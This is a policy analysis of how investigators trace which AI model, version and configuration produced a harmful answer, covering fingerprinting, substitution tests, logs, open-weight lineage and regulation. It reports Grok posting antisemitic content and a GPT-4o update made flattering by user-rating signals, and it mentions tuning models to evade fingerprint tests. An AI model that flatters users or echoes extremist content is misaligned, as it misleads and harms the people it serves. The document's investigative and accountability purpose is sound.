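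Investigators with access to the weights can often tell a student from a fine-tune, because a fine-tune of the suspected source should match it in both weights and answers. If only the answers match, the developer may have distilled the suspected source deliberately, trained on public web pages that happened to contain its answers, or used a third model that had learned from it. A similarity score alone can't distinguish these cases or show whether the developer had permission.

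Responsibility is harder to assign too. If the pharmacy chatbot's model had learned from a teacher's answers to confuse daily and weekly doses, the teacher would be part of the explanation. But the teacher's developer may not have known that the student existed, and the student's developer chose the training data.

### The 2026 accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using its model Claude to improve their own models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. As evidence, Anthropic cited IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure, and reports from partners that had seen the same users, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI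 labs of Claude distillation*. Anthropic said the request metadata had led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek.

A joint advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named the same companies in September, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. It describes the routes the companies allegedly used, including resellers known as "transfer stations", and lists the American models they targeted. The agencies acknowledge that distillation is also a legitimate technique.

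The lists are detailed but need careful reading. The one for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. R1 came out in early 2025, so they can't have helped train its original version. They could have contributed to a later update, but the list doesn't show which versions of R1 and V3 it covers.

A third kind of evidence comes from Chinese sources. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, which describe increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

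Account records can show who collected the answers, but not whether those answers were used to train a particular model. Resemblance is evidence about the model itself and doesn't show how the developer got the answers. Ko and colleagues found that most of Kimi-K2.6's texts looked like Claude's, which fits the accusation against Moonshot but would be much weaker evidence without the account records. Moonshot's training records would be better evidence than either the resemblance or the account records.

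### What a court or regulator would need

Zhang, Xu and Zheng intend SELF for the stage of an investigation that requires "legally admissible proof". Courts decide whether evidence is admissible. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, US federal courts consider whether anyone has tested a method, how often it gives wrong results, what standards govern its use and whether other experts accept it.

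Showing that a test has a low error rate takes many comparisons. If a test gives no false matches in n independent comparisons, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 independent comparisons without a false match. Zhu and colleagues had 141 pairs of unrelated models, but the pairs came from only 21 models and so weren't fully independent. The first version of their test avoids this problem because it gives an exact p-value that doesn't depend on a benchmark, though a court would still have to accept its assumptions about training.

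To show that a chatbot runs one company's fine-tune, an expert also needs to know how often the test confuses that fine-tune with others built on the same base model. An error rate measured on unrelated models would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. *Who Trained This Adapter?* (2026), which tries to identify small add-ons to a model's weights, therefore requires comparison models from the same family that do the same task.

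An expert could tell the court that a match is 950 times as likely if the lab's model is the source as if an unrelated model is. The probability that the lab's model is the source also depends on how many other models could have been the source and on the rest of the evidence. Converting the 950 directly into a 99.9% probability ignores these factors, a mistake that lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy.

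To preserve the evidence, investigators should save every question and answer, the list of candidates, the threshold and the test software. Preferably, they should fix the threshold before anyone sees a score. If they have weights, they should record a hash of the file and check that these are the weights that ran the service, since a company could hand over a different model. Running the model on the saved questions and comparing its answers with the service's would expose a crude substitution.

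The other side's expert must be able to rerun the test, which makes it harder to keep the questions secret, and a company that learns the questions can train its model to evade them. Publishing the method while keeping some questions private worked in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*. The same approach didn't protect LLMmap from Zhang, Li and Wang's disguises, probably because the hidden questions were too similar to ones the provider could practise on. A court-appointed examiner with temporary access to both models' weights could avoid much of this problem.

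A fingerprint match can have consequences without a court case. In 2024 the developers of Llama3-V released it without crediting MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, the model it came from. Nasery and colleagues report that public scrutiny, using black-box fingerprinting, eventually led to Llama3-V's withdrawal. A regulator could also act on evidence too weak for a final judgment. In the methotrexate case, a match to the lab's model would be a good reason to demand the software firm's training records, which would show whose model the firm had started from and what it had changed.

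## Can investigators establish which version and settings were running?

Suppose the software firm's training records show which model its chatbot came from. Investigators still need to know how that model was configured when the patient asked about her methotrexate, because the same weights can give a safe or a dangerous answer depending on the settings.

Temperature is a simple example. At each step a model gives every possible next token a score z, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities:

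P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The temperature, T, affects how likely a chatbot is to choose each word. Suppose it has written "take 15 mg once a" and is choosing between "week" and "day". If "day" has a 5% chance at T = 1, it has about a 0.3% chance at T = 0.5 and a 12% chance at T = 1.5, with no change to the weights. A misprinted leaflet or a new line in the system prompt could shift the odds much further. A host may also compress the weights by storing each one with fewer digits, which slightly changes every calculation.

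Several AI companies have had to work out which part of a configuration had gone wrong. Even with full access to their own systems, it sometimes took them weeks.

### Grok's instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. In May 2025 it started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports three incidents that year in which X's users got Grok with a modified prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

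In July, Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had reactivated deprecated instructions for 16 hours. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reports that xAI blamed the prompt, not the underlying model, saying an outdated instruction had led Grok to copy the tone of the posts it was answering, even extremist ones.

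Outsiders had some evidence because xAI publishes Grok's instructions. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that the company had updated them over the 4 July weekend, telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Anyone could have tried that wording on the model to see whether its answers got worse. But a published file can't show what other code added to the prompt, and xAI blamed that code. Checking xAI's explanation would require the deployed code and the full prompt the model received.

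xAI's explanation also doesn't clear the model. Another company's model might have received the same instructions and still refused to praise Hitler, in which case both the prompt and Grok's training were causes.

### A new GPT-4o under the old name

The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o overly flattering changed the model's weights. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since launching it there in May 2024. Each involved new training, but the model's name stayed the same.

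OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Someone who complained about "GPT-4o" that week could have been using the old weights, the new weights, or the new weights with the revised prompt. The date of the conversation would narrow this down, but two people using ChatGPT during the rollout or the rollback could have had different versions at the same time.

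OpenAI identified the update from users' feedback and its own monitoring after the launch. Its pre-launch tests had mostly looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that changes which had each looked beneficial had together weakened the signal that limited flattery. Testing this explanation properly would mean retraining the model with one change removed at a time, which no outsider could do.

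An outsider with saved conversations could have worked out when the behaviour changed, but would have struggled to tell whether new weights or a new prompt had caused it. OpenAI admits that it didn't announce the update proactively and that it gave too little detail in its release notes about what had changed.

### Faults in the software around Claude

In August and September 2025, customers using Anthropic's model Claude got worse answers even though the company hadn't changed the weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults:

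- From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, but 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to how Anthropic spread its traffic.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.
- Code deployed at about the same time exposed a bug in a compiler (software that translates programs for a particular chip), which sometimes made the most probable next token disappear from the choices.

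Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and its standard tests didn't detect the problem. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations had run just before it and whether debugging tools were enabled. Engineers eventually reproduced it in a small test program. They never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but undid the change there too as a precaution.

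The second and third faults didn't affect the copies of Claude that Amazon and Google host, so a customer who used more than one of these services might have suspected Anthropic's servers instead of the model. Customers would have found it very hard to trace the faults any further from outside the company. Anthropic announced on its *Model output quality* (2025) page on 12 September that it had found the root causes, and it published the full explanation on 17 September, 43 days after the first fault began.

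A case from spring 2026 separates the model from its configuration even more clearly. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had complained that it was getting worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces this to three changes in the product, none of which affected customers who called the models directly through the API. Somebody who used the model Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, and left the settings alone, went through five configurations in under seven weeks:

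| Dates in 2026 | Configuration |
|---|---|
| 4–26 March | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium |
| 26 March – 7 April | Medium effort, plus a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour |
| 7–10 April | High effort, with the bug still present |
| 10–16 April | High effort, bug fixed |
| 16–20 April | High effort, with a new instruction to keep answers short |

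The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, and two unrelated experiments inside the company helped hide it. Engineers checked the prompt by removing its lines one at a time and running a wider set of tests. One test showed that the new instruction lowered performance by 3%.

Outsiders had a better chance here than in the other cases. Claude Code has version numbers, and its requests to the API included the effort level and the instruction to delete old reasoning. A customer who kept copies of those requests could probably have found at least these two changes without Anthropic's help.

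### Is the provider running the model it names?

Those three companies investigated their own services and published what they found. Customers of a less candid provider can compare its answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this with about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts. They measured the similarity of two answers by the share of positions at which both have the same character. If P is the trusted copy, Q is the service and s is the average similarity between pairs of answers, the distance is

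D = s(P, P) + s(Q, Q) − 2 s(P, Q)

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy agree at 20% of positions on average, two from the service agree at 25%, and one from each agree at 21%. D is then 0.20 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.21 = 0.03. If the copy and the service always ran the same model in the same way, D would be close to zero, so the test estimates how often chance alone would produce a distance this large.

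In summer 2024, 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models failed the test. Gao and colleagues measured a distance of 0.03 for one service run by the search company Perplexity, about the same as the distance between that Llama model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Compressed weights or a wrongly implemented temperature setting can also cause a failure, so the result doesn't show that Perplexity had swapped the model. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed any optimisation that would alter the answers.

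Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 unofficial services that resell access to leading models, and 187 research papers that had used them. They tested 24 models offered by three of these services. Eleven failed an identity check with LLMmap, and another three gave answers very different from the official model's. LLMmap makes mistakes, so a single failure is only grounds for suspicion. But accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was 84% with Google's official Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 37% with the resellers, a gap that would be dangerous whatever the cause.

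Newer tests are cheaper and reliably detect complete swaps. *KBF* (2026), which uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a provider money and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests a service by asking it to pick from short lists of letters, numbers, colours and the like. Models differ in which items they pick most often, so 250 requests, costing less than five cents, were enough to detect most swaps among 16 current models.

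The same data can reveal partial substitution. If the named model picks blue 80% of the time, a cheaper one picks it 20% of the time and the service picks it 68% of the time, then the cheaper model is handling a share r of requests where

0.80 (1 − r) + 0.20 r = 0.68

so r is 20%. This wouldn't tell the patient which of the two models had answered her.

The harder problem is that honest providers change settings too. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that system prompts added by providers cause text-based tests to wrongly flag honest providers for swapping models. Its own test compares an agent's tool choices instead, and detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models tried. Miao and colleagues found that changed settings alone could make the right model fail their test, and they say the test can't distinguish a swapped model from added documents, tools or other changes to the service.

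*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm, describes a method designed to allow for this. A new setting tends to make all of a service's answers slightly more or less probable under the named model, whereas partial substitution adds a few very improbable ones. The method adjusts for the general shift, then counts the answers that are still unusually improbable. On 26 honest services, its false alarm rate was never above 6.9%. When a provider swapped 10% of its answers, the method, using 200 requests, detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trials, while an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test never did. In one trial, with an older model from the same family, API-TAIL detected nothing.

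These tests describe a service as it is now, but the patient got her answer weeks ago. Investigators could look further back if somebody had been monitoring the service all along. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities returned for the next token. They found 37 likely changes. Checking one service this way every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. Most services don't return probabilities, but *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a test that needs only the tokens themselves and worked on 131 services. A regulator could run either test on public services and know to the hour when each one changed, but not what changed.

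### Records made at the time

Investigators can establish the rest only from records made on the day of the answer. The simplest record is the version name in the request. Digital Matters' *How to Pin AI Model Versions So Your CMS Plugins Keep Working* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of name at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google: an alias, which the provider can move to a newer model, and a pinned name, which stays with one version. A pinned name shows which version the customer requested, but it would not have helped investigators during Anthropic's faults, even though it would have been correct.

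A hash is a code that identifies an exact file. SHA-256, a common method, turns the word "hello" into a 64-character code beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. Changing one weight in a trillion also gives a model file a completely different hash, so a mismatch doesn't show how much has changed. A host that compressed the weights and a firm that retrained them would both get new hashes. Investigators can also hash a system prompt, a set of filter rules or a dosing leaflet, which might matter more in the methotrexate case.

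A lab can digitally sign a file's hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The signature establishes whose file it is, but not that the hosting company loaded it. A component inventory lists all the parts of a system with their versions and, ideally, their hashes, but its accuracy depends on the operator.

Identifiers for agents would help the people whose systems the agents contact. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests to websites, so a site can check who sent them. If OpenAI's internal agents had done the same, Services Australia could have found the company's name in its own server logs in June, instead of learning it from an email in September. The signature identifies the company running the agent but not the model or its settings.

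Hardware attestation comes closest to showing what ran. A secure part of the chip measures the software as it starts and signs the result, which can include a hash of the weights. Apple uses attestation in its Private Cloud Compute service, where a phone checks a server's software before sending it any data. The prompt and retrieved documents arrive after startup, so the operator has to log them separately. Attestation also would not have revealed Anthropic's compiler bug, because the servers were running exactly the software the company had approved.

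Investigators can also recompute an answer from the saved request, weights and software. They may not get the same words even with the same random seed, because other customers' requests and differences between chips slightly alter the arithmetic. Chauvin and colleagues saw GPT-4.1's probabilities for one fixed prompt fluctuate over two weeks. Investigators can learn more by comparing how probable the logged answer is under each possible configuration. If the daily dose had a 4% chance with the misprinted leaflet and a 0.02% chance with a correct one, the answer is 200 times as likely with the misprint. Cryptographic proofs could in principle confirm a computation without repeating it, but Gao and colleagues cited one method that took 41 minutes per prediction for a small image model.

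| Record | What it establishes | Cost and privacy | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned version name | Which version the customer requested | Almost free | Offered by major providers |
| Request log | What went in and came out, when, and for which account | Storage; may contain medical or other private details | Common, but often kept only briefly |
| Hash | That two files are identical | Very cheap; reveals almost nothing | Common for downloaded files |
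| Signature | Who vouched for a file | The signer must protect a secret key | Voluntary |
| Component inventory | What the operator says it installed | Upkeep; may help attackers | Mostly voluntary for AI models |
| Agent identifier | Who runs the agent | May make users easier to track | Some commercial agents |
| Attestation | Which software and weights a machine loaded | Special hardware and engineering | Some cloud services |
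| Recomputation | Which configurations fit the logged answer | Needs old weights, old software and the private conversation | Mainly debugging and research |

The law requires few of these records. The EU's AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but those duties have been postponed to December 2027, and a pharmacy chatbot would probably not be covered anyway. China's Cybersecurity Law also requires network logs to be kept for at least six months, but they need not include a chatbot's prompt or settings.

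### A central list or records on demand?

A registry that listed every configuration might have to handle far more updates than China's does now. China has 2,200 filed services and registered applications. If each changed its configuration once a week, the CAC would receive about 114,000 updates a year, whereas its latest two-month list contains one change. A central collection of system prompts and filter rules would also attract thieves, since it would show them what each service blocks.

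The more serious objection is that companies can list only the configurations they know about. xAI would not have registered instructions it thought it had retired, and Anthropic would not have registered a compiler bug. The pharmacy employee who switched off the dose filter would probably not have told a regulator either. Automatic records from the running system can reveal at least some of these departures from the registered configuration.

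A deployer that keeps its own records could delete or rewrite them after an accident, or go out of business. By the time Zhang and colleagues published, four of the 17 resellers they had identified had closed. A registry could reduce the risk of tampering by collecting only a hash of each deployer's log every day. Investigators who later demanded the log could check that nobody had altered it since, although a log that was false from the start would still pass. To keep the records available if it closes, a deployer could leave an encrypted copy with a third party.

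How long deployers should keep records depends on what is in them. Conversations contain private details, which is a good reason to delete them after some months. Keeping them for only thirty days would have been too short in the methotrexate patient's case, and perhaps in the Medicare breach. A log of changes to prompts, filters, documents and model versions usually contains nothing about customers, so a deployer could keep it for years at little cost.

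The two logs need something to connect them. The server that produces an answer could attach a short code identifying its current configuration, and the website could display that code under the reply. The code has to come from that server, because the website would not detect that a request had gone to the wrong one. A patient with only a screenshot could then tell investigators which entry in the change log to ask for, even after the company had deleted her conversation.

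## What happens to tracing when model weights can be downloaded?

A configuration code under each reply helps trace harmful behaviour only if whoever runs the model includes the code and keeps the matching log. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without doing either.

Suppose the pharmacy chain had downloaded the software firm's fine-tune and run it on its own computer. The only record of the patient's question would be in the chain's own log, if it kept one, because no hosting company would be involved. The chain could also have given the model any name. Neither the lab nor the software firm could withdraw the model. OpenAI could undo its flattering GPT-4o update only because it ran the model itself. If the software firm published a corrected version, the chain's old copy would keep giving the wrong dose until someone replaced it.

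| Link | A provider runs the model | The user runs a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The provider knows which customer sent the request | There may be no account |
| Log | The provider may have one | Only the operator may have one |
| Version | The provider controls the version name | The operator can use any name |
| Withdrawal | The provider can replace or switch off the model | Existing copies keep working |
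| Lineage | The developer has training records | The weights still carry traces of their parent |

### What investigators can still find

Investigators who can get the weights file can often identify the model's family with a fingerprint such as the one by He and colleagues, but they have much weaker evidence if they can only send it prompts.

A seized computer could be better evidence than a provider's log. It may hold the weights, system prompt, filters and retrieved documents together, whereas investigators of an online service might have to request them from several companies. But investigators have to find the computer first. For a scam run from someone's home, they would usually trace it through the person's account with a model provider, and there is no such account when the person runs downloaded weights.

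The site that published the weights also has useful records. Hugging Face lists each model's uploader, creation date and last change, along with a code that identifies the exact state of its files. If the pharmacy's file matches a published one, investigators learn which version it is and which account uploaded it. The public page shows how many times a model was downloaded, but not who downloaded it. Even a private list of downloaders would be incomplete, because people can pass copies on.

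That leaves the deployer, who can say which model it uses. Investigators depend much more on the deployer's answer when the model has open weights, because there may be no provider to contradict a false one.

### Nearly three million models

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. They found 191,072 recorded links between a fine-tune and its parent. About 21% of those fine-tunes also had a recorded grandparent, and about 6% had a great-grandparent. When they also counted other kinds of alteration, some family lines went back nearly 40 generations.

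Most families are much shallower. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants over five generations, but only two of its 18 direct children had children of their own. Thirteen of the 18 were quantised copies, which have compressed weights. Tracing one of those copies to IBM would take one step if the uploader had named the parent.

The site has grown by more than half since that study. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, counted 2,942,466 public models. Developers added about 1.15 million in 2025. Only 97,940 models, about 3%, had more than 100 downloads, so an investigator could start with a much shorter list by checking those first. The total also includes models for images, speech and other tasks that could not have written a chatbot's answer.

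People do use the altered versions. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of downloads to fine-tunes, 16% to models with continued pretraining (further training on large amounts of general or specialised data) and 4% to quantised copies.

Hugging Face lets uploaders name a model's parent but doesn't require them to or check what they enter. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) cite a 2025 survey in which more than 60% of models had no documented parent. Some of these were trained from scratch and have no parent, so the share with a missing record must be lower. But Laufer and colleagues could map only the relationships that uploaders had declared, so their family trees leave out an unknown number of related models.

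Other parts of a model's page can sometimes fill the gap. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested a simple program that ignored the official parent field and listed every model named in the description. For 2,055 derived models whose base was known, the list included the right base in 54.3% of cases, nearly always as the first name. A model's configuration file may also name its starting point, but *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) treats such names as unverified because many refer to private locations and match no public model. The training software may have recorded only a folder on the developer's own computer.

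Models tend to be less well documented the further they are from the base model. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's description was about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derived models had descriptions containing phrases such as "automatically generated". An investigator therefore tends to find the least information about the version that someone deployed. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one important metadata field missing or wrong, although a missing licence hinders tracing much less than an incorrectly listed parent model.

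Many developers don't trace a model's ancestry very far. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 50 people who publish language models and 95 who build software with them. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users said they traced a model beyond its immediate parent. Fewer than one in ten of those invited took part, and people interested in the subject were probably more likely to answer, so the true shares may be lower.

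Merging complicates tracing because a merged model has two or more parents. Laufer and colleagues found merges much rarer than other kinds of derived model, but suggested that enough of them could eventually connect nearly all the families on the site into one. An investigator would then learn very little from knowing that a model belonged to that family. The proportions in which its parents were mixed would be more useful. Bin Adil and Aamir recovered such proportions from small samples of the weights, and for one merge their estimates were within 0.011 of the published values.

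These figures don't show how many variants lack their parent's safeguards. The metadata has no standard field for that, so a count would depend on uploaders mentioning the change in the model's name or description, which some have good reason not to do. Download figures also don't show how many copies are running on servers that strangers can reach over the internet, because a single download may supply a thousand such servers or none.

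### How outsiders learned what Composer 2 was

Companies do not always voluntarily disclose the base model they used. In March 2026, the US company Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was based on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a developer called Fynn identified the Chinese model within hours. Fynn sent Cursor's internet traffic through a program on a local computer and saw that Cursor was requesting a model named "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast", under an account called "anysphere". The name includes the base model, the kind of further training (reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers) and what looks like a date.

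The label wasn't proof, but Anysphere had little reason to name another company's product in a label it didn't expect customers to see. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, confirmed the connection within hours. Co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged the company should have mentioned Kimi from the start.

The discovery depended on an oversight. Anysphere had blocked this kind of interception for Cursor's previous model, and it quickly did the same for Composer 2. If Anysphere had renamed the model, Fynn would have seen nothing useful. Kimi's weights were public, but outsiders couldn't have compared them with Composer 2's, which weren't. They would have had to rely on tests of the model's answers, and Anysphere's extensive further training might have made those tests less reliable.

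In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot said it was proud that Kimi had provided the foundation for Composer 2, and that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks as part of an "authorized commercial partnership". Fireworks therefore presumably had records of what Composer 2 ran on, even though Cursor's customers didn't know. Although Cursor had permission to use Kimi, according to Moonshot, VentureBeat suggested that it may not at first have met the attribution terms of the model's licence.

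Cursor later became more open about its base models. When it released the first Composer model in October 2025, its researcher Sasha Rush was asked directly about the base model and responded by talking about reinforcement learning, as Willison noted at the time. After the discovery, Rush named Kimi K2.5 in *A technical report on Composer 2*. Cursor also named it as the base of the next version, Composer 2.5.

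This case suggests that voluntary disclosure works poorly when naming the base model could embarrass a company. It is only one case, though, and companies that name their base model at launch don't attract the same attention. VentureBeat pointed out that investors valued Cursor at nearly $30 billion partly as an AI research company, and that some American customers worry about Chinese models.

Disclosure then brought political scrutiny. In April, two committees of the US House of Representatives asked Anysphere and the holiday rental company Airbnb why they had chosen Chinese models and what they had discussed with the developers, as Jones reported in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (2026). The committees wrote to the delivery company DoorDash in July, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese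 AI* (2026). Another company in Cursor's position might respond by disclosing earlier, or by hiding the model's name more carefully.

### Who answers for an altered model

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models set a rule of thumb: a company that alters a model takes on a developer's duties if its training uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. The company becomes the provider of the altered model, but its duties cover only the alteration.

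Composer 2 would easily exceed the one-third threshold. Robinson said that about a quarter of the total computation came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor's own training. Cursor therefore used about three times as much computation as the original model, or nine times the threshold. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead reports the quarter as a share of pretraining, but Cursor would still be above the threshold on that reading.

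The software firm in the methotrexate case would fall far short of the test. For a given model, the computation is roughly proportional to the number of training tokens. If the lab had used 15 trillion tokens, the firm would need more than 5 trillion to pass, which is 250,000 times as many as the 20 million tokens of pharmacists' replies. The firm could still be the provider of the chatbot, which is a separate role under the AI Act, but it would not take on the duties for a general-purpose model.

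The test measures how much training a company did, which can be a poor guide to how much it changed the model's behaviour. A short fine-tune might teach a model to confuse daily and weekly doses, or to answer requests that the original model refused. China's approach suits this case better, since a company that fine-tunes a model and controls the result probably needs its own filing.

New York's RAISE Act counts both original and later training towards its frontier model threshold of 10^26 operations. Suppose one company trains a base model with 3 × 10^25 operations and another trains it further with 9 × 10^25, the same ratio as for Composer 2. The result is a frontier model, with a total of 1.2 × 10^26 operations. But on the most natural reading it has no frontier developer, because neither company has used enough computation itself. A regulator might instead count the original training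 towards the second company's total, and the wording could be read to allow this.

Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models fall outside the definition, according to the law firm DWT's guide *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The pharmacy chain and the hosting company would therefore have no duties under the Act, however large the model is.

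An earlier version of the RAISE Act also covered smaller models if their developers had spent at least $5 million distilling them from a frontier model, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The final definition depends only on computation.

A lab that trains a large enough model remains a frontier developer after publishing the weights. The Act's definition of "deploy" includes letting others modify or copy a model, so the lab must issue a transparency report when it publishes the weights. The Act is less clear about what the lab must do if someone else modifies the model and the modified version causes harm.

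When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the earlier version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, she wrote in a memorandum that if an "unaffiliated third party" had modified the model, the developer's incident report could "describe limitations on the frontier developer's knowledge". She signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, but the text published by the New York State Senate contains no such clause.

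The omission may make little difference to what a report contains, because a developer can admit what it doesn't know in the incident description and amend the report later. But the memorandum assumed that a developer might report on a model someone else had altered, while the final text requires reports on incidents involving the developer's own frontier models and doesn't specify whether an altered copy still counts as one. A developer also can't report an incident it never hears about.

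The Act also preserves a large developer's right to argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm. This argument will often be reasonable when the weights are open, but the developer would need evidence of what the other party changed. A record of the model's lineage would therefore help the developer as well as the patient.

### Asking for the parent at upload

Hosting sites could require every uploader to name the model's parent or parents, or to select "none" or "unknown". This would take little effort, and training software could fill in the answer automatically if it saved the parent's hash instead of the name of a local folder.

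Making developers fill in the parent-model field might also produce more false answers, which are worse for tracing than blanks. Laufer and colleagues found that licences often became more permissive from parent to child model, sometimes apparently in breach of the parent's terms. A developer who has dropped a restriction on commercial use won't want to name the model that had it.

The site could check answers against the weights. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool takes about two minutes to sample a model with 7 billion weights. At that speed, one computer could check the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads in about 136 days. Larger models might take longer. The tool covers only language models, has reference samples for 37 bases, and can't detect distillation.

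False accusations are the harder problem. Comparing 97,940 models with 37 bases takes about 3.6 million comparisons, so an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce more than 360 false matches. The tool made no errors on 107 unrelated pairs, which is encouraging, but that sample is far too small to establish an error rate that low. A site should therefore ask the uploader to explain a mismatch before changing the public record.

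### Signed records from parent to child

A developer could publish a signed record with each model, giving the hashes of the parent and the new model, the date and the kind of change. An investigator with the pharmacy's file would compute its hash, find the matching record, read the parent's hash and repeat the search until reaching the base model.

Tracing a model back through its ancestors requires a correct record at every generation. If each generation had a 90% chance of having one, independently of the others, an investigator could trace a model back three generations 73% of the time, and 40 generations less than 2% of the time. A record that listed all known ancestors, not just the parent, would avoid much of this loss.

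A signed claim may still be false. Erfan and colleagues describe tools that collect stronger evidence during training. AIBoMGen produces a signed inventory with hashes of the files and details of the training environment. Atlas uses secure hardware and a public log that makes later tampering easier to detect. Both are most useful with developers who want others to trust their models.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can leave out the record, or change one weight so that the hash no longer matches. Fingerprints may still identify the model's family. Together, the two methods could identify the exact version when the developer cooperates, and at least the base model in many other cases.

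### Deployers and cloud companies

A registry could cover only companies that offer an open-weight model to the public or sell access to it, and exempt people who download and run a model for themselves. Each company would provide a contact, the model's parent and the hash of the weights in use.

This would have required Anysphere to name Kimi when it launched Composer 2. The regulator could keep the parent model's name confidential if publishing it would reveal a trade secret, and still have it available for an investigation. A company could still file a false entry, but lying to a regulator carries more risk than leaving a name out of an announcement.

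Cloud companies could check some of these entries. At two bytes per weight, a model with 7 billion weights takes up about 15 GB and can run on an ordinary laptop. Kimi K2.5's trillion weights would fill about 2,000 GB, so most companies that use it will rent the hardware. A host that loads a model for a customer could record the account, the hash and the dates. Composer 2's host could probably have done this with information it already had.

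The check would work less well when a customer rents a bare machine and installs their own software. The cloud company would know who was paying, but might not be able to see which model was running without searching the customer's files. The check would also miss small models on private computers, including many that could give dangerous dosing advice.

### Objections

Privacy is one of the main reasons for running a model at home. A person who asks about an illness or an abusive partner may not want any company to keep the conversation. A rule that made all model software report to its developer would end that privacy, and criminals could remove the reporting code anyway. None of the remedies above requires access to conversations. Lineage records describe models, and the cloud records would contain a customer's name and a hash.

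Some researchers publish anonymously because their findings could anger an employer or a government. Hosting sites can ask uploaders which model theirs was derived from without asking for their legal names, and a researcher can sign several records with the same key under a pseudonym. Investigators could then link those models to each other but not to a person, which is a real drawback if the researcher caused harm deliberately. Pseudonymity seems acceptable for a model that nobody has deployed commercially, since a company that later sells it would have to register under its own name.

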